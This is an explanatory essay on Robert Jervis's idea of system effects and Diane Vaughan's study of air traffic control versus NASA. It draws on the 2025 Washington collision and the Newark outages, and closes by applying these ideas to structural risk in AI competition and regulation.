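# System Effects in Robert Jervis and Diane Vaughan, and Their Use in Reasoning About AI Deployment Risk

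## What did Robert Jervis mean by system effects?

"System effects" is Robert Jervis's term for results that arise from the connections among actors and that nobody could infer from each actor's actions alone. Jervis (1940–2021) was an American political scientist at Columbia University who wrote mostly about war and the threat of war, including how leaders misread one another, why states that want only safety can still end up fighting, and what nuclear weapons changed. In *System Effects* (1997), he used examples from alliances, forests and safety rules to explain why political actions so often have results that nobody wanted. Jack Snyder, a colleague at Columbia, recalled in an essay for Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022) that it was Jervis's favourite among his own books. Francis Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of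 Bob Jervis*, considered it the most underappreciated of them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later used the phrase in a different sense in her study of air traffic control.

On page 6 of the book, Jervis writes that a set of units forms a system when (a) a change in some units, or in the relations between them, produces changes in other parts of the set, and (b) the whole "exhibits properties and behaviors that are different from those of the parts". The political scientist Nuno Monteiro (2013), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, summarizes these conditions as interconnectedness and non-additivity. Jervis disliked the slogan that a whole is greater than the sum of its parts because it sounded metaphysical to him. He wrote that the whole is "different from, not greater than, the sum of the parts".

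Jervis doubted that the current peace among democracies shows that a world made up only of democracies would be peaceful. Democracies may get along because they all face the same threat from autocracies, in which case the reason for their peace would disappear with the last autocracy. Jervis liked hard cases, in which the whole has the opposite character to its parts, as when selfish traders produce an efficient market. Snyder adds a caution about part (b), which is that parts and whole can also come to resemble each other. For example, Germany's exposed position in the middle of Europe led it to become a militarised state, and that state's war plans then made Europe more dangerous.

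In a connected system, an action can affect parties it wasn't aimed at. The economist Scott Page noted in his 1998 review of the book, also titled *System Effects*, that when India and the Soviet Union drew closer in 1971, China and Pakistan also became friendlier with each other. Anyone who looks only at the two parties to a treaty will miss such indirect effects.

Other effects are delayed, and even people watching for them make mistakes. Jervis's example is the corn-hog cycle. When corn is scarce one year, its price rises. Pig farmers, who buy it as feed, cut back on pigs, while corn growers plant more. The next year corn is plentiful and there are few pigs to eat it, so the price collapses. Growers then plant less just as pig farmers expand to use the cheap feed, and the price climbs again. According to Snyder, studies found that small farmers generally expected current prices to continue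 and did not know there was a cycle. Each farmer's decision made sense at that year's prices, but together their decisions kept prices swinging.

### Three kinds of interaction

Jervis distinguished three ways in which actions combine. In one of them, the result cannot be predicted from the separate actions, even when each is well understood. One of his favourite illustrations came from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents. Every component of a plant may prove safe and reliable when tested by itself, but a single unforeseen disturbance can still knock out both a system and its backup.

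Strategies also depend on the strategies of others. In Jervis's account of Vietnam, American success in conventional fighting led the North Vietnamese to choose guerrilla tactics, and they won the war with them.

Behaviour also changes the environment in which everybody acts next. Elephants, for example, make the grasslands they live in. Before the Second World War, Japan expanded to gain military security and economic self-sufficiency, but the expansion strengthened the militarists at home and led to the American embargo, then to the war that ruined Japan. When actors and their surroundings keep changing each other like this, Jervis wrote, "the language of dependent and independent variables becomes problematic", because each is both a cause and an effect.

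A safety rule is enough to show the mechanism with numbers. Page imagines a law that requires safer ladders. Safer ladders cost more, so some people do without and stand on a milk crate on top of a chair. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the stricter standard directly cuts accidents by 1 unit, that the higher price causes 0.8 units of switching to unsafe substitutes, and that each unit of switching adds 2 accidents. Then

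change in accidents = −1 + (0.8 × 2) = −1 + 1.6 = +0.6

Every ladder on sale is safer, but there are more accidents than before. If the hazard per substitute stays the same, the law has no net effect on accidents at 0.5 units of switching and increases them above that. Testing the ladders would not show whether the law reduces or increases accidents.

Jervis collected real examples of rules that he thought had backfired this way. In his account, seat-belt laws led drivers to speed up and kill more pedestrians, and alarms on parked cars led thieves to hijack cars waiting at traffic lights. Sam Peltzman, the economist who made the seat-belt argument famous, found that the first American car-safety rules caused more accidents but less harmful ones, with no net change in driver deaths. In remarks published by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, he called that study "a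 primitive piece of work" and said he would ask a student who handed it in today to redo it. He added that his critics accept that people respond in ways that offset a rule, but still dispute how much. The mechanism is therefore well supported, but whether it is strong enough to make a rule backfire has to be measured.

### Feedback: the balance of power and the dominoes

The responses to a change often act back on it, which is called feedback. Feedback is negative when the responses counter the change, as a thermostat counters a drop in temperature, and positive when they enlarge it, as when wind makes a suspension bridge swing wider and wider until it collapses. Neither term implies approval or disapproval. Jervis remarked that there would not be enough stability for organised society without negative feedback, and no growth without positive feedback.

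Jervis's main example of negative feedback is the balance of power. When a state grows strong enough to threaten the others, they arm and form alliances against it, so its growth provokes the resistance that stops it. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics whose work Jervis both used and criticised, described this as "winning leads to losing". The historical pattern fits fairly well. No single state has come to dominate the others, total wars are rare, defeated powers return to the international community, and small weak states survive.

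Jervis nonetheless doubted the usual explanation. States learn slowly and few are destroyed by their mistakes, so neither learning nor selection would lead them to balance reliably. Joining an alliance against the strongest power is also often not a state's best move. He settled for what he called quasi-equilibrium, in which states push back against one another, but this does not guarantee stability, let alone peace. Snyder recalls an old Yale examination question about when the balance of power had worked most effectively. The supposedly correct answer was 31 July 1914, the eve of the First World War.

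The domino theory is a theory of positive feedback. It holds that when a state gives way on one issue, it earns a reputation for weakness, others press it harder elsewhere, and it suffers further losses. American leaders used it to justify fighting in places of little intrinsic value. Jervis tentatively concluded that the theory was "oversimplified and misleading", but he thought dominoes were more likely to fall when attackers have the advantage over defenders, when important states want spoils and not just security, and in the unsettled years after a large war.

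He also noticed that belief in the theory interferes with any attempt to test it. The steps are these:

1. A leader believes that a concession in one place will invite pressure in others.
2. The leader concedes anyway, perhaps because the place is not worth a war.
3. Expecting the next push, the leader strengthens the remaining commitments with troops, aid or public promises.
4. Rivals see this and hold back.
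5. Nothing else falls, so the prediction of a string of losses turns out false.

Jervis called this the domino theory paradox. If the dominoes stayed up after a concession, a historian cannot tell whether they would have stood anyway or the leader propped them up in time. A clean test would need a leader who conceded and then did nothing, but a leader who believes the theory is the least likely to do that. Monteiro even suggests that the theory might well be true if leaders did not take it for granted. The losses from propping up the dominoes can also exceed what the original concession saved. Page gives the example of President Kennedy, whose compromise over Laos may have led to the American engagement in Vietnam.

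This argument assumes that leaders believe what they say about dominoes, and Snyder thinks that many did not. He considers the domino theory one of the myths that expansionists use to present their own interests as national security. He cites the discussion of whether to intervene in Korea, in which the American defence secretary, Louis Johnson, said that "Korea is just a symbol". The paradox holds even if leaders were insincere, because it requires only that they take the action at step 3. But in that case we can no longer infer from the action that anyone saw a real danger.

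### Acting in a system

Jervis's last chapter is about what to do in such a world. He thought that an actor could limit the damaging responses open to others and anticipate the responses that remain. His model was the Netherlands, which most theories implied would be unstable because it was so deeply divided among Catholic, Protestant and labour blocs. The Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart explained that it was stable because its leaders saw the danger and acted on it. Lijphart's remedy, drawn from Dutch practice, lets each group choose its own leaders and gives those leaders vetoes, so that they have to decide by consensus. Jervis called this kind of useful pessimism an "action-arousing gloomy vision", a phrase he borrowed from the economist Albert Hirschman.

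He also advised pairing actions. President Truman dismissed General MacArthur while enacting the general's policies. In the ladder case, a regulator could pair the stricter standard with a subsidy that holds the price down. If that cut the switching from 0.8 to 0.3 units, accidents would change by −1 + 0.6, a fall of 0.4, whereas the standard alone produced a rise. Jervis thought some aims are better reached indirectly, such as by dividing power among institutions instead of trusting any one of them to behave. Some are even better reached by starting in the opposite direction, as when Cincinnatus and Washington gained standing by giving up power.

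Page, who recommended the book highly, thought this advice was circular. It assumes either "that we know what will happen next", which Jervis denies throughout the book, or that making a system more complicated will keep it out of trouble, which Page found just as dubious. To choose the subsidy, for example, the regulator has to know that people will switch, what they will switch to and roughly how many will switch. Snyder similarly objects that an actor may not know which two things to do. The actor can't always wait and see, either, because the reaction may have gathered its own momentum by the time it is visible.

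The objection is a good one, but it does not apply to all of the advice. Page himself observes that he rarely steps into a known hole. Dutch instability was a known hole, and so were the dominoes for those who believed in them. People had named these dangers in advance and did not need a precise forecast to prevent them. Jervis has much less to offer on reactions that nobody has thought of yet than his confident examples suggest. For these, Page and Snyder both turn to design. Page wants institutions that rule out whole classes of bad outcome. Snyder points to an earlier article in which Jervis recommended verifiable arms agreements that would move nuclear states away from weapons suited to a first strike and towards weapons good only for retaliation. Such an agreement makes the worst moves less attractive, so nobody has to guess the rival's next move.

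### How much of this needs complexity theory?

Steven Durlauf, in *System Effects*, another review that shares the book's title, enjoyed the history and was unimpressed by the science that Jervis attached to it. Durlauf is an economist, and his first complaint is about mathematics. In a linear system, effects are proportional to their causes and simply add up. On page 37 Jervis claims that if a shock followed by an equal and opposite shock leaves a net effect, the system must be nonlinear. That is false. Let the outcome in each period equal this period's shock plus half of the last one:

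y(t) = e(t) + 0.5 e(t−1)

A shock of +1 followed by one of −1 gives outcomes of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 before the system returns to zero. The second shock does not cancel the first, even though the equation only adds and multiplies by a constant. Durlauf finds a similar mistake on page 146, where Jervis infers nonlinearity from positive feedback. A quantity that grows by 10% each period, x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t), has positive feedback but is linear. Durlauf says that Jervis's reasons for calling his systems nonlinear are frequently wrong, but he does not deny that some of the systems are nonlinear.

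His next objection is more serious. Most of the book's surprises are policies that backfired because somebody forgot how people would respond, and economists have long handled these with ordinary linear models. They write down the direct effect of a change on each actor, solve for all the actors together, and may find that the overall effect has the opposite sign. The ladder calculation is an example. The mistake was to leave out switching, and once it is included, the effects do add up, to +0.6. Many of Jervis's examples therefore illustrate part (a) of his definition, the interconnection, but don't much support part (b).

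Durlauf's most serious doubt is whether the vocabulary is useful. Where the Vietnam example is persuasive, it is because of close study of what the two sides did and why, and noting its resemblance to a certain kind of formal system doesn't make it more persuasive. This seems right for cases that historians have already worked through. Durlauf suspects that knowing the vocabulary beforehand would not have helped either, which is harder to judge. Someone drafting a ladder law might do better for having learned to ask what people will use instead, though asking that doesn't require complexity theory.

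The journal *Critical Review* held a symposium on the book in 2012, which its editor, Jeffrey Friedman, republished in *Societal Complexity*. Jervis wrote the closing essay, "System Effects Revisited". Monteiro's contribution defends the kind of question that Jervis asked. He argues that political scientists have come to prize the experiment, in which the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest constant. In a system the rest changes too, so an experiment tends to remove the interactions the researcher wanted to study. Researchers also cannot randomly assign great-power wars. Monteiro argues that scholars who want to publish in the best journals therefore drift towards smaller questions with cleaner answers. Research on nuclear deterrence has only a few crises to draw on and no nuclear exchange, but he thinks we would not be better off forgetting everything written about it. He concludes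 that researchers should study an important question with the best method it allows, even when that method is weak.

Monteiro uses Jervis's approach to explain why American predominance after the Cold War could last. In a world of conventional arms, a state that fears a stronger one must match its power, and a balance of power results. A small nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack changes this because it threatens any attacker with ruin, however strong the attacker is, so the weaker state is safe without catching up. Each state can therefore keep balancing for the sake of its own survival while power across the system as a whole stays unequal. No experiment could have produced this argument, but researchers can still check it against what states do.

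None of this addresses Durlauf's objections about linearity or vocabulary, and Monteiro accepts that his defence limits what researchers can do. They have to hold some interactions fixed to study others, and should claim only that a cause makes an outcome more likely. He imagines sending a scholar back to October 1962 to advise Kennedy on the Cuban missile crisis. He thinks she should brief Kennedy on deterrence, spirals of mutual fear, misperception and reputation, rather than on a single theory, because all of them were at work and none would have been enough alone.

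## What did Diane Vaughan find about system effects in air traffic control?

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Columbia University, uses "system effects" to mean the way conditions and actors outside an organisation change it, and through it the workplace, the tasks and what workers do. She calls these outside conditions and actors the institutional environment, which includes history, politics, money, technology and culture. Her main study of system effects is *Dead Reckoning* (2021), a book on American air traffic control.

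Vaughan traces how events outside an organization affect the work inside it, whereas Jervis looked for results that come from the connections among actors. She gave Larry Au an example in *Q&A with Diane Vaughan, Author of Dead Reckoning* (2022). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the air traffic control system, did not get enough money to hire controllers. Hiring stopped from 1992 through 2004, while controllers who had joined in the 1980s began to retire. When hiring resumed, the FAA changed the training to speed it up, and new controllers started work without the practised skill of the old ones. A budget decision in Washington thus affected what a controller could do when an aircraft left its planned route. This explanation needs evidence for every link, but none of the links has to be nonlinear, so Durlauf's complaints about Jervis's mathematics don't apply to it.

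In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), which condenses her argument, Vaughan places Jervis last in a line of predecessors. The sociologist Robert Merton observed in 1936 that purposeful action always has consequences that nobody anticipated. Barry Turner studied disasters whose early warnings people had overlooked because of what they believed about hazards. The historian Thomas Hughes described how engineers, managers, firms and machines together made up large technical systems. Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in technologies whose parts are complex and tightly coupled. Jervis then examined larger systems, made up of states, in which power and ambition matter. Vaughan thought that few scholars had yet followed a problem through every level from the environment down to the workplace, and that the field still lacked comparisons between an organisation that had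 failed catastrophically and a similar one that had not.

Vaughan's three earlier books were about how things go wrong, and in each she had found early warnings that people missed, misread or ignored. She chose air traffic control because she wanted to study people who catch small errors before they grow. In 1998 she visited Boston Center, a large radar facility in New Hampshire, for a tour.

Vaughan used archives and interviews, and she sat with controllers while they worked, listening to their radio traffic through a headset. She studied four facilities. The tower at Boston's Logan airport handles aircraft at and near the runways, Boston TRACON (terminal radar approach control) handles the middle altitudes, Boston Center handles the high ones, and Bedford, Massachusetts, has a small but busy tower. Because the four pass aircraft to one another, she treated them as a small version of the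 national system. She was there from March 2000 to June 2001 and returned in 2002, after three of the four had handled aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001, and again in autumn 2017. Her study is excellent evidence about how controllers in one region work, but weaker evidence about how safe the national system is.

### One aircraft, two controllers

Vaughan uses the term "dead reckoning" for how air traffic controllers deduce where aircraft will be. The term comes from sailors, who once deduced a ship's position this way when they were out of sight of land. Suppose an airliner has climbed out of Logan and is about to leave the TRACON's airspace for Boston Center's. At 300 knots it covers five nautical miles a minute, so the TRACON controller has to act on where it and everything near it will be. Vaughan also applies the term to organisations, which have to judge where they are heading and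 can't observe their future position either.

Controllers also have to predict people. A pilot may agree to a turn in a tone that suggests trouble. In Columbia News' *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers* (2022), Vaughan describes a trainer telling an apprentice to listen to the voice, because the pilot "won't be able to do what you just asked". A colleague at Boston Center may be too busy to take another aircraft. Controllers can judge such things quickly because they share a body of knowledge, which Vaughan calls ethnocognition. Some of it is common to the whole occupation, and some is specific to one room and its airspace. Much of it is habit, and a review of the book, *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition*, compares it to how a trainee radiologist learns to read an X-ray.

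If the Center controller accepts the airliner at the handover, responsibility for it also passes to the Center. If the Center controller answers "unable", the TRACON controller has to hold the airliner, which crowds the TRACON's own airspace and may force its controllers to refuse aircraft from the next neighbour. The airliner flies two and a half miles during a thirty-second argument. Vaughan uses the term "boundary work" for both passing aircraft across the boundary and settling the quarrels that result. Controllers told her that the stress in the job came from the people they worked with, not the airplanes.

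Vaughan considers these quarrels useful. Air traffic control is formally a hierarchy, but controllers argue openly with colleagues, supervisors, other facilities and FAA management. She calls this a heterarchy, a collaborative form in which people with different views and expertise can disagree across ranks. Controllers also improvise, because national rules and equipment never quite suit a particular piece of airspace, and they continually ask, "How can we make this work here?" Vaughan calls these adjustments repair.

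On 11 September 2001, controllers landed 4,395 aircraft in about two and a quarter hours without an incident, though nobody had practised it. One controller told Vaughan, "if we have to improvise, we improvise from the base", meaning from structure and routine.

### The comparison with NASA

NASA ran the space shuttle under similar constraints. Both agencies move craft to a deadline and depend on skilled technical staff, and Congress or the administration kept both short of money. As the Apollo programme neared its end, NASA's leaders won approval for the shuttle by promising that it would carry cargo like a bus and essentially pay its own way. The budget assumed a launch rate that NASA never achieved, so this political promise put pressure on the people who judged whether the shuttle was safe to fly. NASA also began to contract out work it had done itself, and many of its engineers moved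 to desk jobs coordinating contractors and processing paperwork.

The pressure mattered on the eve of the Challenger launch in January 1986. For years, engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the booster rocket contractor, had found damage to the boosters' O-rings (rubber seals) after flights and, flight by flight, reinterpreted it as acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Record cold was forecast, and in a teleconference linking three sites, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching. NASA managers criticised the engineers' charts, which did contain inconsistencies. Four Thiokol managers then conferred without the engineers and reversed the advice. When NASA asked whether anyone had more to say, the engineers stayed silent, unaware that people at the other sites agreed with them. The shuttle broke up after launch, and all seven astronauts died. In 2003 NASA lost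 a second shuttle, Columbia, after a manager dismissed engineers' requests for satellite photographs of its damaged wing.

Controllers had more power to object, though this came after a major defeat. In 1981 their union went on strike over conditions that included overtime and flawed equipment, and President Reagan fired the strikers. Vaughan's article says there were over 14,000 of them, but the usual figure is a little over 11,000. Later controllers formed a new union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association. In the 1990s, after several public failures with new technology, the Clinton administration gave controllers a legal right to help design and introduce technical and organisational changes. The article's conclusion dates this to 1991, which can't be right, since Clinton took office in January 1993. Neither error affects the argument, which depends only on controllers having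 been fired en masse and later given more power.

### The Boston merger

The best test of that power came when the FAA set out to modernise. Its NextGen programme would replace ground-based navigation with satellite navigation and automate much of the equipment. The FAA would also merge regional TRACONs into large ones to avoid the cost of upgrading decaying 1960s buildings. It had already successfully merged facilities of similar size and complexity, whose controllers could learn to work one another's airspace.

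The Boston consolidation was an experiment because it combined a large TRACON with small ones. The Manchester, New Hampshire, facility moved into the new Boston Consolidated TRACON in January 2004, and a third facility, Cape, was due to follow in 2018. Planners assumed that controllers from the small facilities would learn Boston's harder airspace.

The spacious, comfortable building made it harder for controllers to overhear one another and for supervisors to reach them. Controllers had previously worked elbow to elbow in small dark rooms. Now they sat in a bright, high-ceilinged oval, and one compared the change to going "from a shoe box to an airplane hangar". The automated equipment needed wider and deeper workstations, so neighbours sat further apart and heard even less. Supervisors sat in an inner ring of desks with only three openings, so they could not get to their controllers quickly.

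Pay made things worse because the FAA pays controllers according to the complexity of a facility's traffic. The Manchester controllers therefore received Boston salaries before they could work Boston's airspace, which caused resentment. Because of the staffing shortage, the facility struggled to train newcomers on the automated equipment and Manchester controllers on Boston's sectors at the same time. Boston's controllers easily mastered Manchester's airspace, but the first two Manchester controllers to try Boston's failed early, which devastated everyone. Some senior controllers retired early. Jervis would have called this positive feedback, since each early retirement left fewer people to do the training that the shortage was already delaying.

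Managers, union representatives and controllers from both facilities formed a joint work group, which was not very cooperative at first. With help from FAA architects and technicians, the group split the inner ring into two smaller ones with four exits each. It also divided the airspace into Boston North and Boston South, with some sectors shared by both groups of controllers and others worked by only one. Pay would match a controller's skill level, so Manchester controllers could stay with the airspace they knew or work their way up. The work group wrote a code of conduct, and senior controllers taught day by day, on and off position, a common way of working. The FAA later used the facility as a prototype for other mergers of large and small TRACONs.

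This is persuasive evidence that the controllers fixed the arrangements they complained about, but the article gives no error figures from before and after, so it doesn't show how much safer the traffic became. Repair was also slow. Vaughan's plans of the room show the original layout in 2004 and the redesigned inner ring in 2017, and controllers had to keep aircraft apart in the meantime.

From the two agencies she draws a list of what system effects will produce in any complex organisation:

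- difficulty in predicting how a change will affect structure, culture, thinking and everyday work
- new liabilities from technical and organisational innovations
- trouble with modernising, when the new has to fit onto the old
- failure by insiders and outsiders to identify systemic causes, so that accidents repeat
- tension between standard rules and local conditions
- loss of practised skills through automation
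- a possible role for workers in starting changes and repairs that make the organisation resilient

The loss of skill is the hardest of these to trace to a cause. Automation let aircraft follow standard routes without a pilot or controller managing them. Vaughan told Au that when aircraft came off those routes, neither pilots nor new controllers could handle it. But the new controllers had also gone through the faster training, so her observations can't show how much of their weakness came from automation and how much from training. She also thinks that technology will probably never replace controllers, because it can't supply the interpretation that handovers need. Her fieldwork supports that claim for the automation she observed, but it ended in 2017, before anyone could offer AI agents for the job.

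### Does heterarchy explain the difference?

Vaughan concludes that hierarchy and disempowered engineers explain NASA's repeated failures, and that heterarchy and empowered controllers explain the resilience of air traffic control. Two cases cannot establish this, because the agencies differed in too many other ways. Airliners are standardised and the shuttle was experimental, so engineers expected to find damage on the shuttle that would have grounded an airliner. Controllers handle aircraft all day and learn within minutes whether a decision worked, whereas NASA had flown the shuttle only two dozen times before Challenger. Any of these differences could give air traffic control a better safety record even without heterarchy.

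Her own account also shows that NASA had built disagreement into its procedures. Its work groups combined people from different specialties so that they would challenge one another, and its pre-launch reviews were adversarial, with 150 people taking part in the last one. These procedures still failed. The number of people who may object therefore seems to matter less than what happens when someone with authority dislikes the objection. A better test would keep the aircraft, the union and the task the same, and look at a place where managers did not listen to controllers.

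### Washington and Newark, 2025

An event close to that test occurred on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. Vaughan does not appear to have commented publicly on the collision or on the failures at Newark later that year, so we can only infer what they imply for her account.

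The National Transportation Safety Board set out the probable cause in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. The first causes it listed were the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to review the route or act on recommendations, and the system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid one another. It also faulted the helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (2026), presented the final report's full analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, and much of that analysis resembles Vaughan's work.

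Airlines bunched their flights into the same half-hours. The approach facility had agreed to deliver arrivals four miles apart, but about 40% of the time the gap was smaller. A system for smoothing the flow had been in place for at least ten years, and the facility's controllers had trained on it, but the FAA had never activated it. In February 2025 the project was on hold for lack of money. The tower's controllers therefore made their own gaps. They asked some pilots bound for the main runway to circle to runway 33 instead, and let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight. A helicopter on the riverbank route at its maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner landing on runway 33. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the airliner in sight, but he was probably looking at the lights of a different one.

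The tower's operations manager testified that controllers would "just make it work". Vaughan heard almost the same phrase in Boston, where it meant repair. In Washington, he said, it meant "pushing the line", and the investigators cited her Challenger book and called the result normalisation of deviance. Both habits begin when skilled people adjust a rule or a routine to get through the day and nothing bad happens. They seem to differ in what the adjustment does to the underlying problem. The Boston work group changed the room, the sectors and the pay, while the Washington controllers compensated for a route and a volume of traffic that they had no power to change. They compensated so well that FAA reviewers who saw the strain did not recognise what it meant. Similarly, in Jervis's domino paradox, precautions that work remove the evidence that they were needed.

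A working group of controllers had proposed moving or eliminating that stretch of the helicopter route after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, and they proposed it again in later years. They recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA left it in place. They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but it refused because the term applied to movements on the ground. In 2023 the approach facility asked for a lower arrival rate, and its manager later said the request had gone no higher because it was "too political". All these controllers had the union and the rights that Vaughan credits with saving Boston, but their managers overruled or ignored them, much as NASA's managers had done to the engineers. Part of the reason may be that the rights she describes cover innovations, and the helicopter route already existed.

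So the collision strengthens her account of how an organization's environment affects its workplace, but weakens her contrast between the two agencies. It also complicates her warnings about staffing. The tower was below its staffing target, but the investigators found that enough people were on duty that night to staff the helicopter position separately. The supervisor had left one controller to handle both helicopters and airliners. Some controllers preferred this because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. In Vaughan's terms, they were avoiding boundary work, but combining the positions meant that no second person was watching the helicopters.

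Newark resembles the Boston merger more closely. New York TRACON, on Long Island, had trouble hiring, partly because so few trainees succeeded there (Michigan Public, 2025). In July 2024 the FAA moved control of Newark's airspace to Philadelphia and required 17 controllers to relocate, according to Shepardson of Reuters. Newsday reported that the union opposed the plan and said it would make staffing worse.

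On 28 April 2025 the controllers guiding Newark's traffic lost radar and radio for nearly 90 seconds (Versprille 2025, *Newark radar failure left controllers blind for 90 seconds*). In a letter to the FAA, Congresswoman Mikie Sherrill (2025) listed two more failures by 11 May and said that three controllers were on duty for several hours on the evening of 12 May, when the target was 14. The FAA (2025) attributed that week's delays to runway construction, staffing and technology. The Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of the move.

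The union's warning fits Vaughan's claim that the people who do the work foresee problems that officials miss. But understaffing at the Long Island facility was also a real problem, and leaving the controllers there would not have solved it. Newark also shows the limits of what controllers can repair. Philadelphia received its radar and radio data from a facility in New York, according to FLYING's *Duffy Requests Audit of FAA Handling of Newark Airspace*. Controllers can rearrange a room or redraw a sector, but when that data stops arriving they can't see the aircraft or speak to the pilots, and their skill can't replace a backup line that the FAA has not installed.

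## How far does Jervis's account explain AI competition and deployment?

Writers on AI rarely cite *System Effects*. The clearest citation is in Johnson's article on automating the OODA loop, a model of military decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The article lists "Jervis 1997" beside Perrow's book on accidents as systems theory, but doesn't use either to support a particular claim. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, cites Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues tell policymakers to look for feedback loops and unintended consequences. They never mention Jervis, though one of them is Robert Axelrod, a political scientist best known for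 his work on how rivals come to cooperate. AI writers who make arguments like Jervis's seem mostly not to have taken them from him.

### Structural risk

The closest parallel is the idea of structural risk, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described in *Thinking About Risks From AI* without naming Jervis. In early 2019, writers on the dangers of AI usually sorted them into accidents, in which a system malfunctions, and misuse, in which someone uses it for a bad purpose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories tend to focus attention on only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation changes what people do with the technology. Structural risks can arise even when nobody misuses the technology and it works as designed.

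Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Moving an army by rail depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading of 1914, this helped to push governments that were mostly acting in self-defence into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence. If AI helps one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses them. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons. The example is close to Jervis's point that behaviour changes the environment in which everybody acts next.

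The other main example shows the opposite effect, that of the surroundings on the technology. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

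This is a system effect in Vaughan's sense more than in Jervis's, because outside pressure reached the engineers' daily work. It also fits the structural perspective less well than the railways do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that in many situations changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, but here one decision to leave the brake enabled would have prevented the crash. They would have to argue that the same pressure would have led somebody to take a different shortcut later, which is plausible but can't be established from a single crash.

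Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, whose reference list does not include Jervis, divides structural risks by where the trouble starts:

- **Antecedent structural causes.** Existing norms or incentives make AI more dangerous. For example, developers' habit of sharing their work openly could spread a flawed model that nobody can recall.
- **Antecedent AI system causes.** The technology changes its surroundings, as when recommendation algorithms gradually make users' preferences more extreme and more predictable.
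- **Deleterious feedback loops.** Responses strengthen one another. Companies cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors, states invest in AI for security reasons, and the investment intensifies the race among the companies.

Kilian concedes that the classification has a chicken-and-egg problem and writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so the last category is not really separate from the others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) likewise treats the economy, politics and the military as connected subsystems to explain how smaller harms could accumulate into a catastrophe.

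Kilian's account of the rivalry between the United States and China shows that we can identify a feedback loop without knowing its net effect. China removed barriers between civilian research and its army, mistrust grew, and the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. (Kilian attributes the restrictions to the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidises American factories. They come from separate export controls.) Smugglers then set up a black market, and China sped up its own chipmaking. These responses worked against the restrictions, but China may still have ended up with fewer good chips than it would otherwise have had. Kilian draws the forces in such races as arrows with plus and minus signs, which don't show which effect is larger. Durlauf's criticism of Jervis, that the vocabulary of complexity adds little to a close study of the case, applies here too.

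Dafoe later generalised the argument in *AI Governance*. A race can push competitors to sacrifice safety, and he argues that it can also push them to sacrifice anything else they value that makes them less competitive, such as privacy or equality. He calls this value erosion. One objection is that two centuries of fierce competition have coincided with longer and freer lives. Dafoe replies that industrial economies needed educated, free workers, so competition rewarded the states that had them. AI could end this by making human labour much less valuable.

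Jervis gives a reason to distinguish states from firms. He doubted that selection disciplines states, because few perish from their mistakes, whereas firms often go bankrupt. If he was right, competition should erode values faster among firms than among states, and a state that gave up some advantage to protect privacy would usually survive. Dafoe's argument does not include this distinction, though an economist could have reached it without Jervis.

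### Complexity and the timing of regulation

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) use this vocabulary to advise governments in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They think governments should be able to act early and on a large scale, should keep revising their rules as they learn, and should require less evidence before acting when a harm could spread through connected systems. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, without waiting for the final report.

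Their argument about timing comes from pandemics. Closing a border works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is, and may be useless by the time the evidence is complete. The losses from acting early often add up steadily, while the harm from delay can multiply. In an invented example, a safeguard causes 2 units of loss a month and would prevent harm that starts at 1 unit a month and doubles every month. Waiting six months for better evidence avoids 12 units of loss but allows 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 units of harm. If the harm stays at 1 unit a month, waiting avoids the same loss and allows only 6 units of harm.

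The advice therefore depends on whether the harm will multiply, which the regulator doesn't yet know. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system connects to others, such as the power grid. That is a sensible clue, and it partly answers Page's complaint that such advice assumes we know what will happen next. But early rules also provoke responses. LaForge and colleagues warn that policymakers may panic about a new AI function and regulate it in a way that locks in features that later prove more dangerous. Both papers start from complexity theory, which doesn't show whether regulating too late or too early is the more likely mistake.

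*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) comes closest to the ladder example. The European Union and others sort AI systems into risk categories and regulate the riskier ones more strictly. Paz argues that firms will design around the categories. They can split a high-risk system into modules that each fall below the threshold, or pass the risk on to their customers, so that compliance rises while the harm moves elsewhere. He thinks better risk scores cannot fix this, because risk depends on how people respond rather than being a fixed property of a product.

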